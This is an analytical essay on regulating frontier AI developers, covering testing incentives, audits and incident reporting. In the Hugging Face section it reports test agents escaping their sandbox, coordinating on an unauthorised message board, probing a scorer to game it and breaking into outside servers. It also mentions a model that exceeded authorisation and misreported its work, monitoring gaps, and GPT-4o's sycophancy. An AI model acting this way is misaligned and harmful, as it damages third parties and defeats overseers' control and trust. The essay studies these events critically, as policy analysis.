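A developer that must document its tests still decides how thorough to make them. More testing costs money and delays sales, and the developer alone bears that cost, while other people suffer much of the damage if the model does harm. The developer also decides what the public learns about the tests, so outsiders may never find out that it cut them short. Critics of self-regulation expect these incentives to weaken any safety plan that a company writes for itself. The usual reply is that a dangerous model also hurts the developer's business, and that the law can increase the damage to the business.

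### Why two careful companies might both cut their tests

Suppose two companies, Alpha and Beta, are about to release competing models. Each can either finish its safety tests or skip half of them and launch three months earlier. The table shows each company's profit in millions of dollars, using invented figures:

| | Beta tests fully | Beta cuts its tests |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha tests fully | Alpha 100, Beta 100 | Alpha 40, Beta 140 |
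| Alpha cuts its tests | Alpha 140, Beta 40 | Alpha 60, Beta 60 |

If Beta tests fully, Alpha can earn 140 by cutting its tests and launching first, compared with 100 if it tests fully too. If Beta cuts its tests, Alpha earns 60 by doing the same and only 40 by testing fully and launching late. So Alpha does better to cut its tests whatever Beta does, and so does Beta. They end up with 60 each, instead of the 100 each they would have earned if both had tested fully, because neither gets a head start and both are more likely to have an accident that drives customers away. The table leaves out the harm to everyone else, which could be far larger than either company's loss.

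A penalty for cutting tests changes the result. If a company that cuts its tests expects to pay $50 million, it earns $90 million instead of $140 million when its rival tests fully, and $10 million instead of $60 million when its rival doesn't. Testing is then the better choice in both cases. A $30 million penalty would not be enough, since a company whose rival tests fully could still earn $110 million by cutting its tests, $10 million more than it would earn by testing. The chance of getting caught matters as much as the size of the fine. If the government catches only one offender in ten, the fine has to exceed $400 million to outweigh the $40 million gain.

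Developers compete again with every new model, so each might stay careful for as long as the others do. But they would have to know how thoroughly the others test, and mostly they don't. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Scott Wiener and two legislators from New York and Illinois called on the leading companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact. A pact would have the same weakness unless somebody could check that its members kept to it.

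The example also suggests why a company might ask for regulation, since a rule that binds both companies gives each of them 100 instead of 60. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 so that developers would have to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing. It had lobbied against the law a year earlier (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Darren Kimura, who runs a company that specialises in AI control systems, said the cost of this monitoring could become a "moat" that protects OpenAI from smaller rivals, but he also thought the protections might be necessary. California could reduce the disadvantage to smaller rivals by applying the new duty only to developers above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold.

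### Promises that have weakened

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported the finding. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, so it may judge such changes harshly. But the companies publish their plans, so others can check the finding by comparing versions.

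Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A reasonable argument for this clause is that a company holding back alone may just lose customers to a less careful rival, without making anyone safer. But if every developer adopted such a clause, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them. SB 53 does not prevent this, because it holds a company to its own framework, including any exceptions.

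Developers have also published safety reports late or not at all. In March 2025 Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing its model card. The next month OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. SB 53 has since set a deadline for these reports. The law should work fairly well here because anyone can notice a missing document, though it is much harder to notice that a company has run fewer tests than it could have.

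### The model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had intended to use in ChatGPT and in its coding tool, Codex. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within what users had authorised and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done.

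OpenAI gave up a planned launch because of its own tests, and no regulator appears to have ordered it to. This is the best recent evidence that commercial pressure does not always win, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, so the company was giving up only an improvement. State attorneys general were also investigating the company over the Hugging Face break-in. And customers don't want a coding agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so caution conflicted with sales less than usual. The conflict would be greater over a flaw that harmed only people who weren't customers.

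*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) gives OpenAI a fair amount of credit but argues that a private company should not make such a decision. OpenAI chose the tests, set the passing standard and judged the result. Managers under more financial pressure could have looked at the same results and released the model.

### How OpenAI interpreted its own framework

The main public dispute over whether a developer followed its own safety framework began in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model meant to help it regain the lead over rivals such as Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model was the company's first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The framework called for special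 safeguards at that level, in case a model deceived people, sabotaged safety research or hid its abilities.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI released the model without those safeguards and therefore broke SB 53. OpenAI replied that the framework required the safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. The company conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intention in the model's safety report.

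One critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project also doubted that OpenAI could know the model lacked long-range autonomy, since an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks independently. OpenAI admits that it has no definitive test for this ability. It relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, including an internal safety advisory group.

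OpenAI may have believed its interpretation was right, but it settled the meaning of an unclear promise in its own favour, in a document it published as it released the model. It could have changed the framework first and published a reason, which SB 53 allows. The episode supports the worry that a company's lawyers will decide what a broad commitment means if no official does so beforehand. A regulator could reduce the problem by asking developers to settle such questions in writing before release.

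Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called OpenAI's alleged breach of the law "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets". The California Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating. No public finding seems to have followed, so the breach remains an allegation.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The Hugging Face break-in happened five months later, while OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software weaknesses. The models ran as agents in an environment that was supposed to be isolated.

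Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' conduct for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they counted about 1,200 agents that had communicated on an unauthorised message board, 700 of which joined the attack. The agents had already found a way to produce the test's answers. They were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked, so that their answers would pass as proper solutions.

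OpenAI had several opportunities to notice the problem earlier. The following dates come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and Forlini's account:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents going online without permission | The leaders who handled later alerts did not realise how much this mattered |
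| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
| 5 July | An alert led staff to discover that agents had taken control of an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | No monitor warned the researchers running the test | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
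| 19–20 July | A security alert led to an investigation | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, told Hugging Face and began containing them |

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or data. OpenAI reported that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

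OpenAI had switched off some safeguards during the test. It had reason to do so, because a model that refuses to attack anything will score badly on a test of attacking ability, and the company needs to know what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards. It had less reason to leave the test unmonitored. OpenAI already used other AI systems to read the written reasoning of models during much of its training, and of most agents that its staff used for coding, but not during these evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This estimate is probably a little optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors after learning what to look for.

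Money may help explain the gap. Monitoring takes computing power that a company could use for research, and stopping a test delays a model. But OpenAI's account is also consistent with a failure to imagine what the agents could do and with poor communication, since the people who saw the early signs were not the people handling the alerts. To distinguish between these explanations, an investigator would need to know why the on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June and whether anyone had refused to pay for monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta later said their models had also hacked real systems during tests. That suggests the problem isn't limited to one company's culture, and competition could have affected all three companies in the same way.

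After the break-in, OpenAI paused some training, moved staff to safety work and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold. It now requires monitoring for all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. Staff who receive the most serious alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, a sufficiently serious alert like the one on 27 June would probably have stopped the test. But OpenAI set these rules itself and could relax them once attention has moved elsewhere.

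### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions, because its internal culture put growth and speed before safety. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

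The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. OpenAI's report accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. According to the complaint, OpenAI says that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. OpenAI's report instead says that OpenAI learned of it from its own alert on 19 July and then told Hugging Face, although Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion by then.

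The state also alleges that OpenAI has kept other incidents from the public. According to the complaint, as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, OpenAI disclosed at most about a third of them. The figures may count different kinds of event, though. An agent that briefly opens a forbidden web page and one that breaks into another company could both count as losses of control, and a company might reasonably publish only the second. The state would need a list of all the incidents to tell whether the undisclosed ones were trivial or embarrassing. It alleges that OpenAI refused to provide enough detail and answered subpoenas mostly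 with public material and redacted messages.

OpenAI denies that it has been secretive. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), a spokesperson said that the company had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. The company also said that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. This is a fair complaint about how California chose its defendant. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) gives it some support, reporting that METR has told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. But OpenAI could be typical and still have broken the law, and the quoted statement does not explain the gap between 80 and 27.

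The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public-nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The caption does not mention SB 53, and news reports on the suit describe only the other two grounds, probably because SB 53's reporting duty did not cover the break-in. The state could try to prove that OpenAI broke its safety framework, but the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute shows how easily a company can argue about what its framework means. It is simpler to allege that OpenAI promised constant oversight and did not provide it. SB 53 could still come up later, because a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

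### What incident reports could change

A broader duty to report incidents would make officials more likely to learn of a failure. Voluntary reporting has improved since July. In September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misalignment, along with its first six reports (*Our framework for reporting model misalignment*). In October it disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

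Those delays show a weakness in any reporting duty that starts when a developer discovers an incident. SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery to report, so a company that monitors its tests badly will find fewer incidents and can report them later. California could avoid this by requiring developers to monitor their tests as well as report what they find, which is close to what OpenAI proposed. It could also require them to report how much of their testing they monitor, so that officials don't mistake few reported incidents for a good record.

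### What employees could change

Employees can sometimes reveal what a company knows but would rather not disclose. Many are worried enough to speak publicly. Mission Local reported that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter calling for slower development, and that an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over safety. If OpenAI deliberately hid serious incidents, as California alleges, an employee with access to the list of incidents could have told the state long before it learned of them through a subpoena.

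Whistleblowing would probably have done less to prevent the break-in itself. The team that saw the strange behaviour in May would have had to recognise the danger, which the leaders who responded in July apparently failed to do. SB 53 might not have protected a worried member of that team either, since it covers only some safety staff and mainly concerns catastrophic dangers. It would be sensible to extend protection to any employee who reports a model's unauthorised access to outside systems. Employees who own company shares would still lose money if a report delayed the company's products, and anyone who reported a colleague's mistake might find it hard to keep working there.

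### What penalties could change

California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000. A company with yearly revenue of $500 million, the threshold for SB 53's heavier duties, takes in that much in about seven hours, and OpenAI's revenue is far higher. If the court instead counted a misleading safety promise as a separate violation for each of a million users, the penalty would be $2.5 billion per defendant.

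SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also small compared with the possible gain from an early launch. In the example of Alpha and Beta, cutting tests was worth up to $40 million, so a single maximum fine would not change either company's choice even if the state caught every offender. The EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover could. If regulators caught one offender in ten, they would need a fine of $400 million to deter the companies, which they could impose only on a company with a turnover above about $13.3 billion. If they caught nine in ten, a fine of about $45 million would be enough, and the turnover needed would fall to about $1.5 billion. Better detection would therefore let a government deter much smaller developers without raising the maximum fine.

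The other remedies in California's suit may worry OpenAI more than the fines. According to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), the state wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged violations and wants a judge to order changes to its practices. Such an order could require OpenAI to monitor its tests and let the state check that it does. OpenAI could not relax that legal duty by itself, but its competitors would not be bound by the order and could still gain by testing less.

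## Whether audits can be independent and deep enough

Unlike a court order against one company, a law could require every large developer to let an outside auditor examine its work each year. These audits would help only if the auditor could see enough to notice a problem and had no reason to keep quiet about it. Both conditions are hard to meet for AI, because developers closely guard the most revealing information, and the few organisations able to understand it usually depend on those developers for access and sometimes for money.

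### What an auditor would examine

*A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) proposes separate audits of the company developing a model, the model itself before release, and the products built on it.

A **governance audit** would aim to find out who is responsible for each risk and whether they can do anything about it. The auditor would ask for organisation charts, minutes of release decisions, records of how staff collected and filtered the data, and interviews with the people involved. An auditor visiting OpenAI in June 2026 might have found that staff who saw agents going online without permission had no reliable way to warn the people handling security alerts. That finding would have been useful even though it concerned no particular model.

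In a **model audit**, the auditor would ask for the model itself, its training data and the developer's test results. Mökander and colleagues suggest checking at least how well the model performs, how it handles unexpected requests, and whether someone can extract private information from it. Researchers have recovered training images from image generators such as Stable Diffusion, so an auditor could try the same with a new model and might find that it reproduces photographs of private individuals.

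An **application audit** examines one use of a model. For a law firm's assistant, the auditor would want a description of its purpose, a log of its answers and the model developer's list of the model's limitations. The auditor might find that the firm was using the assistant to advise Spanish-speaking clients even though the developer had warned that the model was unreliable in Spanish. The auditor could find this only if an earlier model audit had identified the weakness. The developer should also receive the logs to help it improve the model.

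Mökander and colleagues want every developer of a generative model to undergo audits of both the company and the model, but would use application audits more selectively. They distinguish compliance audits, which compare a company or product with a fixed standard, from risk audits, which are more open-ended searches for what could go wrong. They prefer risk audits for companies and models because no standard could list all the harms of a general-purpose model. This is sensible, but it gives the auditor more discretion and makes it harder for a second auditor to judge the first one's work.

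Auditing only a developer's best-known model would be a mistake. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that developers have many models at once, including research versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An audit could correctly conclude that the public model was well controlled and still miss a more dangerous internal one. The Hugging Face break-in, which involved an internal-only research model, illustrates this risk.

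### How much an auditor can see

Auditors describe their access to a model with terms from software testing:

| Access | What the auditor can do | What this might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send requests and read the answers | The model gives instructions for making a known poison |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | The model came close to giving a forbidden answer |
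| White-box | Examine and change the weights, and fine-tune the model | Safety training hid a dangerous ability without removing it |
| Outside-the-box | Read training data, code, documents and internal test results | The developer ran a test five times and published the best score |

The last kind is separate from the others. An auditor could read every document about a model without seeing its weights, or the reverse.

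*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that putting questions to a model and reading its answers is a poor basis for an audit on its own. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible requests, so they have to guess which ones matter and can easily miss a backdoor or an unusual way around the safeguards. They also can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter, which matters because someone who stole the weights could run the model without the filter. And a developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

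White-box access makes the search less dependent on guessing. An auditor with the weights can calculate how a small change to a request would affect the answer, and use this to search for requests that make the model misbehave. Fine-tuning the model on a few examples can show whether it still has a dangerous ability that its refusals hide. Outside-the-box information helps the auditor choose what to test and trace a fault to the decision that caused it, although even complete training records often don't reveal how a model will behave.

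Google argued the opposite to the EU in 2021, when it lobbied on a draft of the AI Act. It said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google's claim is partly right about source code, since a neural network's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, but that is a reason to let auditors see the weights as well.

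*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a better case for black-box testing, which works on any kind of model, shows how the system really behaves, and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. The paper treats such testing as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position that an audit should state what access the auditor had and that closer scrutiny requires more access.

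### Secrecy and security

Deeper access creates risks for the developer. Someone who copied the weights could run the model without its safeguards, and an auditor working for several developers might carry one company's secrets to another. Privacy law and export controls may also restrict who can see some material. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen.

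The usual answer is to let auditors inspect a model without taking anything away. They can work at the developer's offices, on computers the developer monitors, under contracts that make them liable for leaks. Companies already use similar arrangements when a potential buyer inspects their books. Casper and colleagues also describe a technical system that lets auditors run any test on the model through a controlled connection but prevents them from copying the weights. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a related system that protects both sides' information, though only with small models that Anthropic does not sell.

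A developer that monitors the auditor's computer may also learn the test questions, so Brundage and colleagues want test environments that hide the auditor's work from the developer. Hiding it would be easier if a third party ran the environments, but the developer would then have to trust that party with its model's weights.

Secrecy therefore justifies controlling auditors' access much more than refusing it. A stronger objection to audits may be that an auditor with full access can still have a reason to write a favourable report.

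### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best experiment on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories must be audited every year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test, run with the state's pollution regulator, of a different way of choosing, paying and checking the auditors.

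Under Gujarat's ordinary audit system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollution. A plant could reportedly buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, which was often less than the measurements would have cost, so some auditors probably never took them. Suspiciously many reports put pollution just below the legal limit. The state had rules meant to prevent bad audits. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for only three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. The regulator still considered the reports so unreliable that it barely used them.

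The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. 3ie, an organisation that helped to fund the study, puts the number under the new system at 233. The rest carried on as before. For the plants in the new system, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not dismiss it.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
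3. An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Repeat visits to some of the other plants, which were still under the old system, showed that 29% of audits there falsely reported a reading as within the limit. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully when the plant wasn't choosing and paying them. This suggests that the false reports didn't happen only because the old system attracted dishonest people.

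About six months after the last audit visit, average pollution was also lower in the reformed group than in the other group, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

This is unusually good evidence because the researchers measured the reform's effects on both the auditors' reports and the harm the audits were meant to prevent. But they introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped by itself. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

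### What carries over to AI

The lesson about choosing and paying auditors carries over best to AI. An AI auditor who hopes for another contract, or for early access to the next model, has much the same reason to be lenient as an auditor in Gujarat. Banning payments that depend on the result doesn't remove that reason, and Gujarat's experience suggests that limiting how long an auditor may serve the same client doesn't either.

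Random assignment is harder with so few auditors. Brundage and colleagues name only four examples of specialised private evaluators (METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular), and these often focus on particular risks. A biology specialist, for example, would be the wrong choice to audit a company's defences against hackers. If only two organisations could do a job, a developer would have a good idea which one to expect and might try to stay on good terms with both.

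Financial rules often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An auditor that did only AI audits would need at least ten clients paying equal fees to stay within the 10% limit, and the United States has only about five to ten frontier AI companies. The auditor would have to find other work or accept a weaker limit.

Repeat checks of AI audits would also have to be more frequent. If each report has a 20% chance of being checked, an auditor who falsifies ten reports has an 89% chance of having at least one checked. An AI auditor who does two large audits a year and falsifies both has only a 36% chance, so a regulator might need to check part of every audit.

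The larger difference is in what the auditor measures. Gujarat had legal limits for pollutants, and a second team could repeat a reading in the same place. An AI regulator could have a second team repeat tests on a saved copy of the model, which, unlike a factory's smoke, would not change between visits. But if the second team found a dangerous ability that the first had missed, it might just be better at bringing out such abilities, so the finding wouldn't show that the first team was dishonest. There is even less agreement on how to measure a company's safety culture, so paying auditors for "accuracy" there could just reward them for agreeing with each other.

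Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical way to test inspectors that might suit AI well. Someone secretly changes the thing being inspected and sees whether the inspector reports the change. A regulator could have a trusted laboratory train a known fault into a copy of a model and give the copy to an auditor. This would test the auditor's skill without requiring agreement on how safe the original model was. However, an auditor who finds planted faults could still miss a fault nobody had thought of.

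### What outside evaluators do now

External evaluations of AI models are usually much shallower than the proposed audits. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Developers rarely gave outsiders access more than a few weeks before release and almost never showed them training data. Some evaluators found that the developer had updated the model mid-test, making their earlier results useless. Google DeepMind often mentioned outside testers in its reports without naming them, so readers couldn't ask them about their work.

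Some outside reviews went deeper. American and British government institutes tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether its models might commit sabotage, and outsiders reviewed OpenAI's safety work on its open-weight model gpt-oss. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models, though as competitors they are hardly neutral, even if they have the necessary skill.

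METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows that a developer can let outsiders study sensitive material when it wants to. But OpenAI agreed to the investigation after a public failure, and auditors should have that kind of access before anything goes wrong.

### Four levels of assurance

The word "audit" could describe anything from a few weeks of questions to years of inspection. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four levels, which would tell readers how far they could rely on the result:

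| Level | Typical length | Main access | Rough cost | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box, plus a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Months or longer | Grey-box; samples of training logs; decision records; staff interviews | $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
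| 3: high | Several years | White-box; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Deception that defeats the monitoring |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Level 3, plus hardware checks and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of cheating |

The proposal recommends level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, it suggested that levels 3 and 4 might become possible during 2027 with heavy investment in the methods. Many of its contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI or might audit it, so they could benefit from a larger market. The cost estimates are very uncertain, but $1 million is a small sum for any company in SB 53's upper tier, so cost doesn't seem a good reason for a large developer to refuse a level 2 audit.

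A level 2 audit would probably have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The auditor could have read the records of the release decision to learn whether OpenAI's staff had already interpreted the unclear promise the way the company later did. A level 1 auditor would probably have had to take OpenAI's word for it.

Neither level would do much to catch a developer that lied carefully. If a company left embarrassing incidents off the list it gave the auditor, a few interviews might not expose the omission. This is a serious limitation, because distrust of developers is one of the main reasons for having audits. A favourable level 1 report could therefore do harm if the public mistook it for a guarantee.

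### Which laws require an audit

Illinois has the only enacted frontier AI law that requires a yearly independent audit of the developer. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as a significant step beyond California and New York. The audit requirement starts in January 2028, a year after the law takes effect, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

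California dropped an audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it. New York's legislature passed one in the RAISE Act, but it was removed during months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed text that preceded final passage, has an auditor check whether a large developer has substantially complied with its duties, including its own safety framework, and assess its internal controls. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of public documents, but the developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict note-taking. The lead auditor signs the report, and the developer publishes a redacted copy within 30 days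 and sends that copy to the state.

Under the bill, the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor and pays it directly, as plants did under Gujarat's old system. The bill does not mention access to weights or set a level of assurance, so a developer could look for an auditor that asked for little. An auditor could also truthfully report that a developer had complied with a very weak framework.

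The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but hardly any exist for frontier AI. Bramwell (2026) objects in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law describes a profession that does not exist. This is slightly unfair to METR and similar organisations, which have been doing related work for years, but they have no established rulebook for this audit.

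The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that a developer may instead comply with a federal standard if that standard matches the state's audit requirement and its rules on incidents and catastrophic risk.

The EU has concentrated on who is fit to test a model. The AI Office is developing a way to score the qualifications and independence of the external evaluators that the Code of Practice calls for, and it presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. In October, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* stated that evaluators should understand the risk they are testing, know how to test for it, and be free of the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The Office may still change the proposal. A good scoring system would make it harder for a developer to hire an evaluator who lacks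 expertise or independence, but a test of a model is narrower than an audit of whether the company followed its rules.

### A permanent board for AI auditors

Someone has to decide what a competent audit includes and what happens to an auditor who does a bad one. Since the Enron scandal, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board has inspected the work of American financial auditors. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, which gave the firm a strong reason to keep its client happy. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit board for AI. The government would approve the board's standards, and the board could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

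An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have created a state commission to write standards for AI audits, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The commission would have set a minimum standard for legal compliance, a higher standard for best practice, and procedures for suspending auditors. The version Governor Newsom signed is voluntary and has a state agency convene working groups instead, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney.

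A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license them. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* presents these measures as the beginnings of a profession. That seems fair, but California has rules for auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire one, while Illinois requires those developers to hire an auditor but has no rules for auditors.

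The case for a permanent board is that models and tests change too quickly for a working group to set lasting standards. A board could also learn from mistakes across many confidential audits, which no single auditor would see. The main objection is that oversight can become routine. Based on its inspections, the accounting board has repeatedly raised concerns about auditors who tick boxes and risk missing larger problems. An AI board would also have to recruit from the small group of experts that developers, auditors and the EU's AI Office already compete for.

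A board would be most useful if it also collected the fees, assigned the auditors and checked a sample of their work, which were the jobs that mattered in Gujarat. If ten developers each needed a $1 million annual audit, and repeating parts of the audits added a fifth to the cost, the board would have to collect about $12 million a year. Developers could probably afford that easily, but they would have to let in an auditor they had not chosen.

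## Whether users' closeness to the model puts the risk beyond the developer's process

Users continue to shape a model after its release, however thoroughly it was audited beforehand. Critics of process regulation conclude that rules on developers miss much of the risk, because the harm arises in conversations that no tester has seen. The usual reply is that developers decide how much influence users have and can monitor what happens after release.

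### How users help to make a model

When someone applies for a loan, the lender enters facts such as the applicant's income into a credit-scoring model, which produces a score. The applicant never interacts with the model directly. Their later repayments might become data for a new version, but nothing they do changes how the current one works. Wang and colleagues add that the developer of such a model often builds it with the customer, such as a lender, so both know what it is for.

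People who use a generative model influence it in at least four ways:

| What the user does | What changes | Who notices the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Writes requests and continues a conversation | The text the model responds to, but not its weights | That user, during the conversation |
| Lets the service remember earlier conversations | Stored notes that the service adds to later conversations | That user, perhaps for years |
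| Rates answers, or lets the company train on chats | The weights of a later version | Potentially every user |
| Fine-tunes the model | The weights of one copy | Everyone who uses that copy |

This blurs the line between developing a model and using it. A ChatGPT user who gives an answer a thumbs-up may be supplying training data for the next update. Someone who spends months teaching a chatbot to act as a devoted friend has, in effect, made a product that nobody tested. A rule that requires tests "before release" works best if development ends at release, but here it continues afterwards.

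Users still have only the influence the developer allows. The developer chooses whether their ratings affect training and whether the service remembers anything. A bad choice about ratings caused the best-documented failure of this kind.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered people, but also fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

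During reinforcement learning, the company scores a model's answers using several reward signals, which cover qualities such as correctness and safety, and decides how much each signal counts. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

An example with invented scores shows how this can go wrong. A user with no savings asks whether to resign tomorrow and start a business. A frank answer gets 8 for quality and 4 for popularity, while a flattering one gets 5 and 9. The frank answer wins by 7.2 to 5.8 if quality makes up 80% of the reward and popularity the rest, but the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6 if quality makes up only half.

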